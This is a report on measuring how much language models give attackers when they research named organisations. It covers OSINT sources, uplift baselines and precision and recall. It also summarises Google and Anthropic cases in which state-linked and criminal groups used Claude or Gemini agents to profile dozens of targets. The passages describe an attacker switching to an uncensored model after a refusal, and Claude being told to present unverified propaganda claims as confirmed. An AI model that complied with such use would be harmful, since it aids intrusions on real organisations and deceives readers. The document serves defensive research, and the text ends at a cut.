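# Measuring how much language models help with reconnaissance against named organisations

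## What is reconnaissance, and what would it mean for a language model to help with it?

In computer security, reconnaissance means gathering information about a target before trying to break in. An intruder who wants to get into a company's network usually starts by learning who works there, which suppliers it uses, what software it runs and which of its systems can be reached from the internet. Much of this is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information collected and analysed from public sources. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about companies, and many can search the web for the answers. A person with a search engine could find much of the same information, so it is not obvious how much a model adds when the target is a named organisation.

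### Reconnaissance in the attack chain

The usual model for placing reconnaissance within an attack comes from three staff at the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages, which it names the kill chain and other writers call the cyberattack chain. In the first, reconnaissance, the intruder researches and selects targets. In weaponisation, the intruder packages malicious software with a means of exploiting a flaw, and in delivery the package travels to the target, for instance by email. The intruder's code runs in the exploitation stage. Installation secures a lasting foothold, and command and control opens a channel for steering the compromised machine from outside. The intruder steals the data or does the intended damage only in the seventh stage, actions on objectives.

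The word "chain" implies that breaking any one stage stops the attack. Defenders have few ways to stop an attack at reconnaissance, even though the earliest stage should be an attractive place to do so. When Hutchins and colleagues matched defences to stages, they found only two for reconnaissance: analysing visits to the organisation's website and blocking unwanted network traffic.

The seven-stage sequence is also a simplification, because intruders keep studying a target after they get in. *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates external reconnaissance, done before any access, from internal reconnaissance, done from inside the network. The attackers who cut off electricity to customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had spent six months on internal reconnaissance. What a model knows about a named organisation should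 matter most in the external phase, when the intruder has only outside sources and cannot yet read the facts from the organisation's own machines.

A more detailed description of attacker behaviour is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and that MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations". Its entries fall into tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. Version 20, current since 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on business networks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Reconnaissance is one of the tactics. Under that heading MITRE ATT&CK has separate entries for information about the victim's organisation, identities, host machines and networks, and more entries for the places where an attacker might look. In general terms, the facts in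 question are these:

- **Organisation:** departments, locations, working routines, suppliers and contractors.
- **People:** who works there, in which role, and how to reach them.
- **Technology:** the hardware and software in use, including security products.
- **Exposed services:** the organisation's internet domains and the systems that outsiders can reach.

Real intruders want information about both an organisation's technology and its people. One example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. Before breaking in, the group studies the target's network layout and security measures, how its users typically behave, and who its key IT staff are, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 joint advisory with US agencies.

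Outside sources cover some of the four groups better than others. Roy and colleagues note that much organisational information is online, but that attackers can obtain only basic technical information from outside and usually have to breach the network for accurate detail. This limits external reconnaissance with or without a model, since a model cannot look up, or have learned in training, information that never left the organisation.

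### Passive research and active contact

*Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) classes reconnaissance as active if the method requires interaction between the attacker and the target's environment, and passive if it does not. Reading a company's annual report is passive, while probing its servers or telephoning its help desk under a false name is active. Interaction leaves traces that a defender may notice. Passive research carries little risk of detection but tends to yield less, which is one reason intruders move on to riskier methods.

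Roy and colleagues consider the line between passive and active reconnaissance too blurred to build a classification on, so they sort techniques by whether the information comes from third parties, people at the target, or the target's own computer systems. They have a point, because someone who reads the target's website contacts its server and may show up in its visitor statistics, yet their survey counts this as passive.

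A language model can make some of the work harder for the target to see. A model that answers from its training data sends the target nothing, and one that searches the web may need only other people's pages. MITRE ATT&CK's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry added in March 2026 to cover this practice, warns that much of the activity happens where the target organisation cannot see it. An agent, which is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, could also carry out active reconnaissance, and the target would have the same chance of noticing it as any other active reconnaissance.

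### What kinds of help a model could give

Suppose an intruder is interested in Quillmere Ferries, a fictional company that runs boats between islands, and has access to a language model.

The model could explain techniques, such as how reconnaissance generally proceeds or what a certain type of public record contains. This is generic attack knowledge, which would be as useful against any other organisation as against the ferry company.

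The model could also draw on memory. If its training data included news stories or staff profiles that mention Quillmere, it may be able to name the company's IT manager or the supplier of its booking system. Reproducing particular content from training data in this way is called memorisation. A model can memorise only what is in its training data, which may contain too little about a small ferry company for the model to have learned anything about it.

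With retrieval, a model uses web search or supplied documents when it answers a question, so it does not need to have heard of Quillmere before. Retrieval may help more by combining pages than by finding any single one. For example, a job advertisement might mention a product and a conference programme might mention the engineer who looks after it, though neither is of much interest alone.

A language model can supply target-specific information, meaning facts true of one organisation, only through memorisation or retrieval. Its general advice can also make a person better at searching, so a longer list of facts about Quillmere does not prove that the model supplied them, and separating the two contributions takes a further calculation. A model may also be right by luck. If it states that Quillmere uses a very common office program, the statement is probably true but is not evidence that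 the model holds any information about Quillmere.

Attackers already use models at this stage. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that reconnaissance was among the uses it found across 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. It is harder to establish what these users gain, because the records often mix the kinds of help. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Its examples of reconnaissance include both generic research on publicly reported software flaws and research on a target's infrastructure and personnel. MITRE's new entry concerns particular people and organisations, but it does not distinguish facts an AI service looks up from facts the model already held.

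### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper someone can do a task with a model than with the best ordinary means available. Target-specific uplift is the part that comes from facts the model supplies about the target. The baseline is what the same person or process achieves without the model, using search engines and existing tools.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts experienced in running uplift experiments and found that studies vary widely in what the comparison group may use. Some restrict it to basic internet search, while others provide specialist software or access to human experts. Paskov and colleagues also distinguish two ideas that people tend to confuse. The control condition is the comparison group inside one study, and the baseline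 is a reference point for comparing results across studies and over time. For reconnaissance, ordinary open-source research is the natural choice for both.

Other reference points can give different answers about the same model. Amazon's safety framework, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reproduces in part, sets its threshold at material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead compares against attackers who use little or no AI. Suppose a new model finds the same facts about Quillmere as a free model that anyone can already download. It adds nothing by Amazon's wording, because the free model is a publicly available tool, but it might add a great deal compared with what attackers could find without AI.

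*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing new models only with existing ones, because each release could then pass as a small step while the total risk kept growing. Using ordinary research without AI as the baseline avoids this problem. That baseline is becoming harder to maintain, however, because AI is now part of everyday software, including search engines, and a researcher who uses none of it is slightly unrealistic.

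### New abilities and faster work

A single uplift score can hide two different changes. Rodriguez and colleagues call it capability uplift when AI improves attackers' skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift when AI increases the speed and scale of attacks. A novice gains capability if a model helps them work out which supplier runs Quillmere's booking system, which they could never have done before. If a professional used to need a day for the same job and now needs ten minutes, they have gained throughput and can spend the rest of the day on other companies.

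Capability and throughput need different measures. A trial can measure capability by the share of people who succeed, and throughput by the time each success takes or the number of targets one person covers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported success and speed separately in a randomised trial of 157 people at the research institute RAND. On the easiest attack sequence, AI access raised completion among novices by 18 percentage points. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. The trial also used models from 2025 and tested offensive skills in set challenges, which differ from research on a real company. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026),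 concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more broadly available.

How much risk quicker or better reconnaissance adds depends on the rest of the attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides risk into factors including the number of attacks each actor makes per year, the probability that each necessary tactic succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack. Quicker reconnaissance mainly increases the number of attacks, while better reconnaissance mainly increases the probability of success. But if an attack takes thirty days and reconnaissance takes up one of them, a model that eliminated that day would shorten the attack by only about three per cent. The time saved becomes important when research on each target is the slow step, as it may be in fraud that relies on a carefully personalised email to every victim.

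### Precision and recall

Finding facts quickly is of little use if they are wrong. Precision is the share of reported facts that are true, and recall is the share of the true facts that the researcher found. (Recall here does not refer to a model's memory.) Suppose the managers of Quillmere Ferries list 20 true facts that an outsider could discover. A researcher looks for them with only a search engine, then starts afresh with a search engine and a model, and writes a report each time. Within each report, every true statement matches a different item on the list.

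| Means | Statements reported | True statements | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 10 | 9 | 9/10 = 90% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Search engine and model | 16 | 12 | 12/16 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |

The model has raised recall by 15 percentage points and lowered precision by the same amount. Whether the researcher is better off depends on how much the errors matter. The researcher now has four false statements instead of one, and an intruder who cannot tell which they are must spend time checking, perhaps by methods that the target can notice. Either measure is easy to inflate on its own. A model could reach high recall by naming every plausible product, or perfect precision by reporting only the company's address.

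Recall is harder to measure than precision. A tester can measure precision by checking the model's statements one at a time, but measuring recall requires a full list of the true facts. For a real organisation, often only its own staff could come close to writing that list.

### Different help, different remedies

Generic attack knowledge raises the risk for every organisation at once, so the model is the obvious place to act. For example, developers can make a model refuse certain questions about vulnerabilities or monitor some kinds of output more closely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. However, developers' formal thresholds cover capabilities well beyond reconnaissance, mostly models that enable non-experts to mount sophisticated attacks or that carry out whole attacks without human intervention. Microsoft places a model in its low tier if it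 helps people gather public information on cyber security threats but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack.

Target-specific help varies with how exposed the organisation is. The same model might help considerably against a company whose staff discuss its systems in public and not at all against one that publishes almost nothing, so a result from one organisation is weak evidence about another. Refusals are a poor safeguard here, because a question about who manages a company's IT could just as well come from a salesperson or a job applicant. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) advises organisations to minimise the amount and sensitivity of the data that outsiders can obtain. This should work reasonably well against retrieval, except where old copies survive, because a search cannot return a deleted page. It does much less about memorisation, because deleting a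 page does not remove its contents from a model that has already trained on it. The organisation must then either change the fact or wait for it to go out of date.

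## Are attackers already using language models to study their targets?

Google and Anthropic have both caught attackers using language models for reconnaissance, some of whom were studying particular organisations. It is much harder to tell from the companies' records whether the models gave the attackers anything that ordinary research would not have.

### State-linked groups and the organisations they study

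The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues is based on the largest collection of cases, which contains more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The collection draws on the activity of known hacking groups from over 20 countries on Gemini, Google's model. Security companies call such groups advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and patient intruders who usually work for a government.

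Rodriguez and colleagues give seven examples under reconnaissance. Three concern the target itself: research on its infrastructure, research on international defence organisations, and help with understanding a public database of the target's staff. The other four, such as research on publicly reported software flaws, are closer to generic attack knowledge. The list has no counts, so it doesn't show what share of the attempts concerned a particular target. The total also covers attempts rather than successes, so it could include requests that Gemini refused or answered badly.

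When MITRE ATT&CK lists a state-linked group under a technique that involves AI, it relies on published reports. The listing usually repeats what a company such as Google has already observed, so it provides less independent evidence than it may appear to.

Google's later reports describe more groups. In November 2025, Joyce, a Google vice-president, described a suspected China-linked group that used Gemini for initial reconnaissance on its targets (*Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported "productivity gains in reconnaissance" among attackers in the last quarter of 2025. According to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, the Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to research its targets, and the North Korean group UNC2970 used it to research targets in the defence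 sector. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Google had also seen a China-linked group ask models for help profiling high-value targets.

"Productivity" suggests that the models helped these groups work faster rather than do things they couldn't do before. None of the groups was new to reconnaissance, and a state-backed group that routinely profiles defence companies would presumably have profiled them without a language model.

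### From asking questions to running agents

In many of the early cases, a person typed questions into a chatbot, but more recent cases involve agents. Hultquist (2026), chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, pointed to the Chinese group APT31 in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as an example of attackers using agents to automate reconnaissance. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a September 2025 operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 targets and ran several intrusions at once.

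Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and three of its cases include the number of organisations involved.

| Operator | Organisations targeted | How AI helped to study them | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage operator | More than 20 | Collected public information and examined email and remote-access systems | Mail records from at least 8 organisations |
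| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | Mapped exposed systems and collected public documents | Several organisations, including an education-technology company and a retailer |
| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | 42 | Carried out reconnaissance before and after gaining access | At least 14 organisations |

The totals do not all measure the same thing. The Russian-speaking operator's "more than 20" includes organisations that appeared in planning and reconnaissance as well as those the operator attacked. The targets included government ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hacktivist's 42 targets were political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and this one person got into at least a third of them.

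The Chinese-speaking group's agents studied foreign government and diplomatic bodies across several regions, but Anthropic found that the operators concentrated their own hands-on work on victims inside China. If agents make it easy to study fifty organisations but people still have time to attack only a few, many of the profiles may never lead to a break-in.

In all of these operations, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including the choice of targets. Anthropic says a human made each targeting decision in the Russian-speaking operator's case. Claude helped study organisations that somebody had already picked.

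Some criminals look for a weakness first and then choose a victim. Anthropic describes affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who collected exposed passwords and access keys in bulk and then targeted whichever organisations these gave them access to. Jones (2026), in *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI*, similarly reports that state-linked and criminal groups use AI to find new targets. This can be very harmful, but it doesn't count as help with reconnaissance against a named organisation, because the attacker doesn't start with one in mind.

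The Google Threat Intelligence Group's most recent report, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026, describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to groups of agents that work on their own. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) presents one of the report's cases as the first of its kind, though the attackers gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. A fully automated attack presumably includes automated reconnaissance.

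### Who was the Russian-speaking operator?

Press accounts describe the operator in Anthropic's September report differently. CyberScoop described a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign, while WDEZ, a radio station's news site, reported on a hacking group whose methods were consistent with those of a known group based in Russia.

Anthropic describes the case under the heading "Russian espionage" and identifies one of the people involved as a Russian speaker whose methods and choice of targets fit Russian state espionage. It considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is a fairly strong attribution, but Anthropic does not state outright that the operator was Midnight Blizzard.

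The uplift depends partly on who the operator was. An intelligence service has analysts, money and years of practice, so it can already study a foreign ministry well without a language model. If the operator was a small contractor, the same use of Claude may have added a good deal more.

### Where the facts came from

Target-specific uplift covers only facts the model supplies, not its processing of information the attacker already has. The published cases include both kinds of help, and some descriptions are too brief to tell them apart.

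Google's catalogue doesn't always make clear whether Gemini supplied information or processed what the attacker already had. "Research target infrastructure" could mean that Gemini named the systems an organisation uses, or that the attacker pasted in a list of systems and asked what they were. Help with a public database of staff sounds more like processing, since the attacker seems to have already known about the database.

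The Russian-speaking operator's public research is clearer. Anthropic reports that the operator used AI to harvest information from public sources and build lists of people to target with fraudulent emails. This counts as retrieval because the facts were public and a person could have collected them by hand or with an ordinary program. The AI may well have saved a lot of time, but Anthropic does not report how much.

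The same operator learned other facts by stealing the software behind a drone's vision system, then spending several days working out how the product was built, which parts it contained and which suppliers it depended on. Suppliers are a standard subject of reconnaissance, and these facts were specific to one company. But they came from the company's own files after the break-in, and public research or training data might not have revealed them.

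The operator also broke into companies that run guest wifi for hotels, and combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to choose whom to target next. The French-speaking hacktivist built a search service over tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen personal data. Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyse stolen information, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Work like this can tell an attacker a great deal about an organisation or its people, but it belongs with internal reconnaissance or planning the next attack, because the attacker needs access to the data first.

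None of these cases clearly involves memorisation, which suggests a test that only asks a model to answer from memory would miss most of the help attackers have visibly been getting. The cases do not rule out that models remember useful information about organisations, because an attacker who asks a chatbot about a company may not know or care whether the answer comes from training data or a web page.

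### What prompt logs show

Developers learn about misuse from activity on their own services. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, instead analyses prompt logs that AI applications left on attackers' own computers. The logs cover products from several developers, including Claude Code and Gemini.

Three kinds of activity stood out in the logs: writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations and campaigns, and looking for software flaws. Research on named organisations is not a separate category, although some of it may fall under campaigns. This doesn't show that attackers rarely do it, because several of the applications are programming tools, which people mostly use for help with programming. Someone who wants to know who runs a company's IT department is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot or use a search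 engine.

The logs are more informative about who benefits. Biasini found that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Novices could write malicious programs that technically worked but struggled to improve them, while advanced users built sophisticated ones. Anthropic concluded nearly the opposite, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

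Differences in how the companies got their cases can partly reconcile the two accounts. Anthropic published its most notable and novel cases, which would naturally include amateurs who did surprisingly well. Biasini had whatever careless attackers left behind, including work too poor for anyone to choose as a case study. For reconnaissance, the answer may depend on the task. Reading a company's public pages takes little expertise, but judging which facts would help an intruder takes more.

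### Errors and overstated findings

The reports offer some indirect evidence that attackers worry about false findings, since several took steps to verify what their AI tools found. In Anthropic's September cases, the Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence when they looked for software flaws. The hacktivist had agents vet findings from different AI models, and a Russian-speaking criminal group retested its agents' findings before adding them to a report.

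These checks mostly concern technical weaknesses, which are comparatively easy to verify because an attempted login either works or fails. Many facts about an organisation, such as who manages its IT, are harder to confirm. A model's precision about people and suppliers could therefore matter more than its precision about software flaws.

Users can also introduce errors. In one influence operation that Anthropic tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That operator was producing propaganda, whereas an intruder needs accurate information about the target and would probably want to keep the caveats.

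### What the records leave out

Each collection has gaps because of how its owner gathered it. Google's catalogue covers only groups that Google already knew about, so it leaves out most ordinary criminals and any undetected state groups. Cisco Talos could read only the logs of attackers who made mistakes. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse".

A developer also mainly sees activity on its own platform. Google is a partial exception because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and Google's own research, and the later editions cover some tools from other companies. Investigators who arrive after a break-in can find traces of an agent that ran on another developer's model, but they are much less likely to find traces of a question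 someone asked a chatbot about the victim weeks earlier.

Some attackers hide among legitimate customers. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month-long campaign, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Others switch to a model without safeguards. Biasini watched one attacker abandon a censored model for an uncensored version, which completed the task. The developer of the first model would have seen the refused request but nothing after it.

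Passive reconnaissance is probably the hardest misuse to detect, because the questions it involves are ordinary. The records therefore probably undercount simple research on organisations and overrepresent dramatic operations, especially those that are easy to notice.

### Why use does not prove uplift

Anthropic tries to measure uplift in its September report, which defines the term as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. The definition is good, but the report has no cases without AI to compare against, because Anthropic found every operator through their use of Claude.

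Suppose an intruder uses a language model to study 50 organisations in a month. If they could have studied 45 with a search engine and existing tools, the model has raised the number by about 11 per cent. If they could have studied only 5, it has raised the number tenfold. The misuse record would be the same in both cases, showing one account that studied 50 organisations in a month.

Anthropic fills the gap with expert judgement. It argues that even a year earlier, campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled operators. This is plausible, and its experts have seen a great many attacks. However, they are estimating what would have happened rather than measuring it, and a comparison between years also reflects other changes, such as in the operators' experience and the supply of stolen passwords. Anthropic also notes that the attacks used familiar methods and that none depended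 on an entirely new technique, which fits the view that much of the gain was in speed and scale.

Timings have the same weakness. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's research in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. That is fast, but the figure covers the whole operation and does not show how long the attackers spent studying their targets, or how long a practised team would have taken without agents.

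It will probably become harder to learn about uplift from real attacks. Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If that is right, there will soon be no attackers without AI to compare against. Researchers would have to run their own comparison, giving some people a model and having others do the same reconnaissance without one.

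## What can be found out about an organisation without a language model?

A researcher without a language model can learn a good deal about most organisations by combining public sources. Databases of internet scans list the systems that outsiders can reach, while job advertisements and staff profiles are more informative about the software used internally. Measuring how much a model helps requires knowing what a researcher can learn from these sources without one.

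### The main public sources

Most outside research on an organisation's technology draws on five kinds of source, besides ordinary search engines and the organisation's own website.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internet scan databases | Systems that outsiders can reach, often with the software and version | Internal systems, and systems that nobody can link to the organisation |
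| Domain and certificate records | Names of websites and online services, and protection against forged email | What many of the services do and whether anyone still uses them |
| Public code | Programming languages, components and development tools | Private projects, and whether the published code is in use |
| Job advertisements | Products that technical staff work with | Technology for which there is no vacancy |
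| Staff profiles | Names, roles and skills | Staff without profiles, and which skills belong to an earlier job |

Websites need digital certificates to prove their identity, and public logs list the certificates that issuers grant. A certificate usually contains the name of the site it protects, so the logs can reveal services that the organisation never advertised.

All five allow passive research. Even with a scan database, users can examine an organisation's systems "without their direct interaction with the target system" (*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, 2025), because the company that runs the database has already contacted those systems.

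### How complete are internet scan databases?

Companies such as Shodan and Censys continually send requests to addresses across the internet and store the replies. The record for a machine can include its approximate location, the service it offers, the software version and known flaws in that version. Organisations cannot easily stay out of these listings. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*, ran 28 decoy machines for a year and found that blocking the scanners' addresses, or moving a service to an unusual port (a numbered channel on a machine), did little to keep a machine from being listed. Of the four databases they studied, only Censys let owners opt out.

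In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) compared five databases in August and September 2024. They looked up 10,000 random internet addresses in each, then contacted the listed services to see which were still there.

| Database | Services listed | Share still live | Estimated distinct live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
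| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

The largest databases had the lowest share of entries still live, which is a form of precision, because they kept old records and, in FOFA's case, many duplicates. All the authors work for Censys, which came out best, so the exact margins deserve some caution. However, the accuracy ranking is more believable because it exactly matched the ranking by how recently each database had scanned its entries.

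The share of services that a scan database lists depends on which ports they use. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys lists 98 per cent of services on the ten most popular ports but only 62 per cent across all 65,000 or so. Censys also lacked about a tenth of the live services in FOFA and ZoomEye, so a researcher can find more by consulting more than one database. The databases differ partly because scanners get different replies depending on where they scan from. In an older study, Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues found that scans from a single network missed between 8 and 18 per cent of machines offering a common remote-login service.

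These figures describe the internet as a whole. Finding a named organisation's systems is a different problem, because a database may list a machine without showing whose it is. *Towards AI-enabled Cyber Threat Assessment in the Health Sector* (2024) found that researchers could not always match machines in Censys to a particular healthcare institution, and that outsourced services were especially difficult to include. If a supplier runs the booking system at Quillmere Ferries, the fictional company from earlier, the record may identify only the supplier. *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) reports that machines can also hide or garble the details that identify their software.

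### A passive search of 129 maritime organisations

For *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, Vallet and Monnier (2026) started from a list of named organisations, as an intruder with a target would. In March 2026 they studied 129 shipowners, ports and related organisations active in France. They combined scan data from Shodan with domain, email and certificate records, search engines, archived pages and the code of public web pages, and they checked every result by hand.

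Vallet and Monnier kept 475 findings, or 3.7 per organisation. Poor protection against forged email made up 37 per cent of the findings, material that search engines had indexed by accident 27 per cent, and exposed services 24 per cent. They rated at least one finding as high or critical at 46 per cent of the organisations, and found nothing at 12 of the 129.

The search was broad but covered only weaknesses, so it left out neutral facts such as who supplies a booking system. It also didn't use job advertisements or staff profiles. Vallet and Monnier work for a security firm and devised the severity ratings themselves, so the counts of findings are more useful than the share they call critical.

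French organisations, many of them small coastal operators, averaged 4.0 findings, compared with 2.3 for the international companies. A company like Quillmere may therefore be quite easy to study without a model, at least for technical weaknesses.

The results also went out of date quickly. When Vallet and Monnier repeated the search in November, 42 of the 79 serious findings they could recheck were gone, although some of the underlying scan records may have expired. During the repeat, their software connected directly to about 150 addresses by mistake. They excluded those results, but the error shows how easily automated research that is meant to be passive can become active.

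### Passwords and keys left in public

Programmers sometimes publish code that still contains passwords, access keys or other credentials, which security researchers call secrets. GitGuardian, a company that detects them, counted 23.8 million in code added to public GitHub projects during 2024. It found at least one secret in 4.61 per cent of the 69.6 million public repositories (project folders) it scanned. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns against treating the total as a census, since it depends on what the detector counts, and a detected secret may no longer work.

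Unchecked counts of leaked secrets can be far too high. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used a dataset of 97,479 possible secrets that pattern-matching had found in 818 public repositories. Manual checks confirmed 15,084 of them, or about 15 per cent. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 open-source Android projects, more than 1,200 per project. That count comes from an automated detector, so it may also be too high.

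Studies that test whether keys work find far fewer. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined 10 million popular websites and found 1,748 valid keys for 14 services. About half of these disappeared within two weeks after the researchers reported them.

Web links can also expose private material, for example when a link opens a document without a password. Some security services publish the links that users submit for checking, and web archives keep old ones. For *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) collected 6,094,475 links from five such sources and flagged 12,331 potential exposures, or about 0.2 per cent. They checked 232 by hand and judged 28 to be false alarms. They had searched for sites that handle payments, logins and documents, so the 0.2 per cent does not apply to links in general.

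These totals cover whole platforms, so they are a poor guide to what an intruder would find on one chosen target. In the maritime study, only three of the 475 findings were secrets in web-page code. A search for exposed credentials will probably turn up nothing for most named organisations, but a baseline should still include it because an exposed credential may matter more than any number of ordinary facts.

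### Scanning compared with what people publish

*Enhancing Technology Fingerprinting Through Human-Generated OSINT* (Malpathak, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, compares two ways of finding out which technologies an organisation uses. Malpathak ran four scanning programs against the public websites and servers of twelve organisations, and separately collected the organisations' job advertisements, the LinkedIn profiles of their technical staff and their public code on GitHub. Malpathak merged different names for the same technology and removed scan results that did not identify a technology, such as certificate details.

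Scanning found between one and five technologies per organisation and 32 in total, counting a technology once for each organisation where it appeared. The published sources produced between 7 and 131 per organisation and 862 in total. Only five detections appeared in both sets of results, four of them at the same organisation. Scanning did not find the other 857 detections from the published sources.

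GitHub contributed to 516 of those 857 detections, LinkedIn to 411 and job advertisements to 199, with some overlap. Job advertisements contributed the fewest, but another source confirmed 77 per cent of the technologies they mentioned, compared with 37 per cent for LinkedIn and 20 per cent for GitHub. The GitHub results may still be correct despite the low agreement, because code can contain details that no recruiter would think to include.

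To compare the two lists for each organisation, Malpathak used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two lists is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose scanning finds 4 technologies at Quillmere Ferries and published sources find 18, with 2 in both lists. The two lists contain 4 + 18 − 2 = 20 distinct technologies, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/20 = 0.1.

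The twelve organisations averaged 0.005, and ten scored zero. These scores exaggerate the disagreement, because the measure always gives a low score when one list is much shorter than the other. One organisation had 3 technologies from scanning and 45 from published sources, so it could not have scored above 3/45, or about 0.07, even if all three had matched. If every scan result for all twelve organisations had also appeared in the published sources, the average would still have been only about 0.07.

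Published sources confirmed 5 of the 32 scan results, or about 16 per cent, which is a more informative figure. The overlap is still small, and this fits Malpathak's explanation that scanning reaches only the outer edge of a network, while staff and recruiters publish details of the software used inside the network.

### What the 94.1 per cent measures

Malpathak's best-known figure is likely to be the average "coverage gain" of 94.1 per cent. Coverage gain is the share of the combined list that scanning did not find. In the Quillmere example it would be 16/20, or 80 per cent.

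The 94 per cent figure may greatly overstate how much of an organisation's technology published sources reveal, because Malpathak built the combined list from the same public sources that the thesis compares, and the organisations did not confirm it. The list omits technologies that no source mentioned, and false detections count as gains. Malpathak acknowledges that the list is not a verified inventory and therefore does not calculate precision or recall.

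Suppose Quillmere's IT manager now checks the 20 technologies against the 40 that the company uses. All 4 scan results are correct, but only 8 of the 16 additions are, because the other 8 come from employees' previous jobs and abandoned projects.

| Means | Technologies listed | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning only | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 100% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Scanning and published sources | 20 | 12 | 12/20 = 60% | 12/40 = 30% |

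The 80 per cent gain in coverage was a rise in recall of 20 percentage points, with a large loss of precision. Results for the real organisations might have been better or worse than this, and the thesis provides no way to tell.

The scanning was also weak. Malpathak left out Shodan and other commercial services so that other researchers could repeat the work cheaply, and argues that these services would still miss internal software. That is probably right for programming languages, which made up about a third of the 857 additions, but better scanning could still have narrowed the gap. Filtering the scan results also mattered. A second comparison in the thesis kept all 110 original results, and its coverage gains average about 87 per cent.

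Most of the twelve were technology companies whose engineers publish a lot. At one healthcare company with little public code, the published sources revealed only seven technologies, and a small ferry company might well be more like that one. The thesis is still good evidence that a researcher who only scans will miss a lot of public information, but how much they would miss at an ordinary organisation remains uncertain.

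### Facts about people

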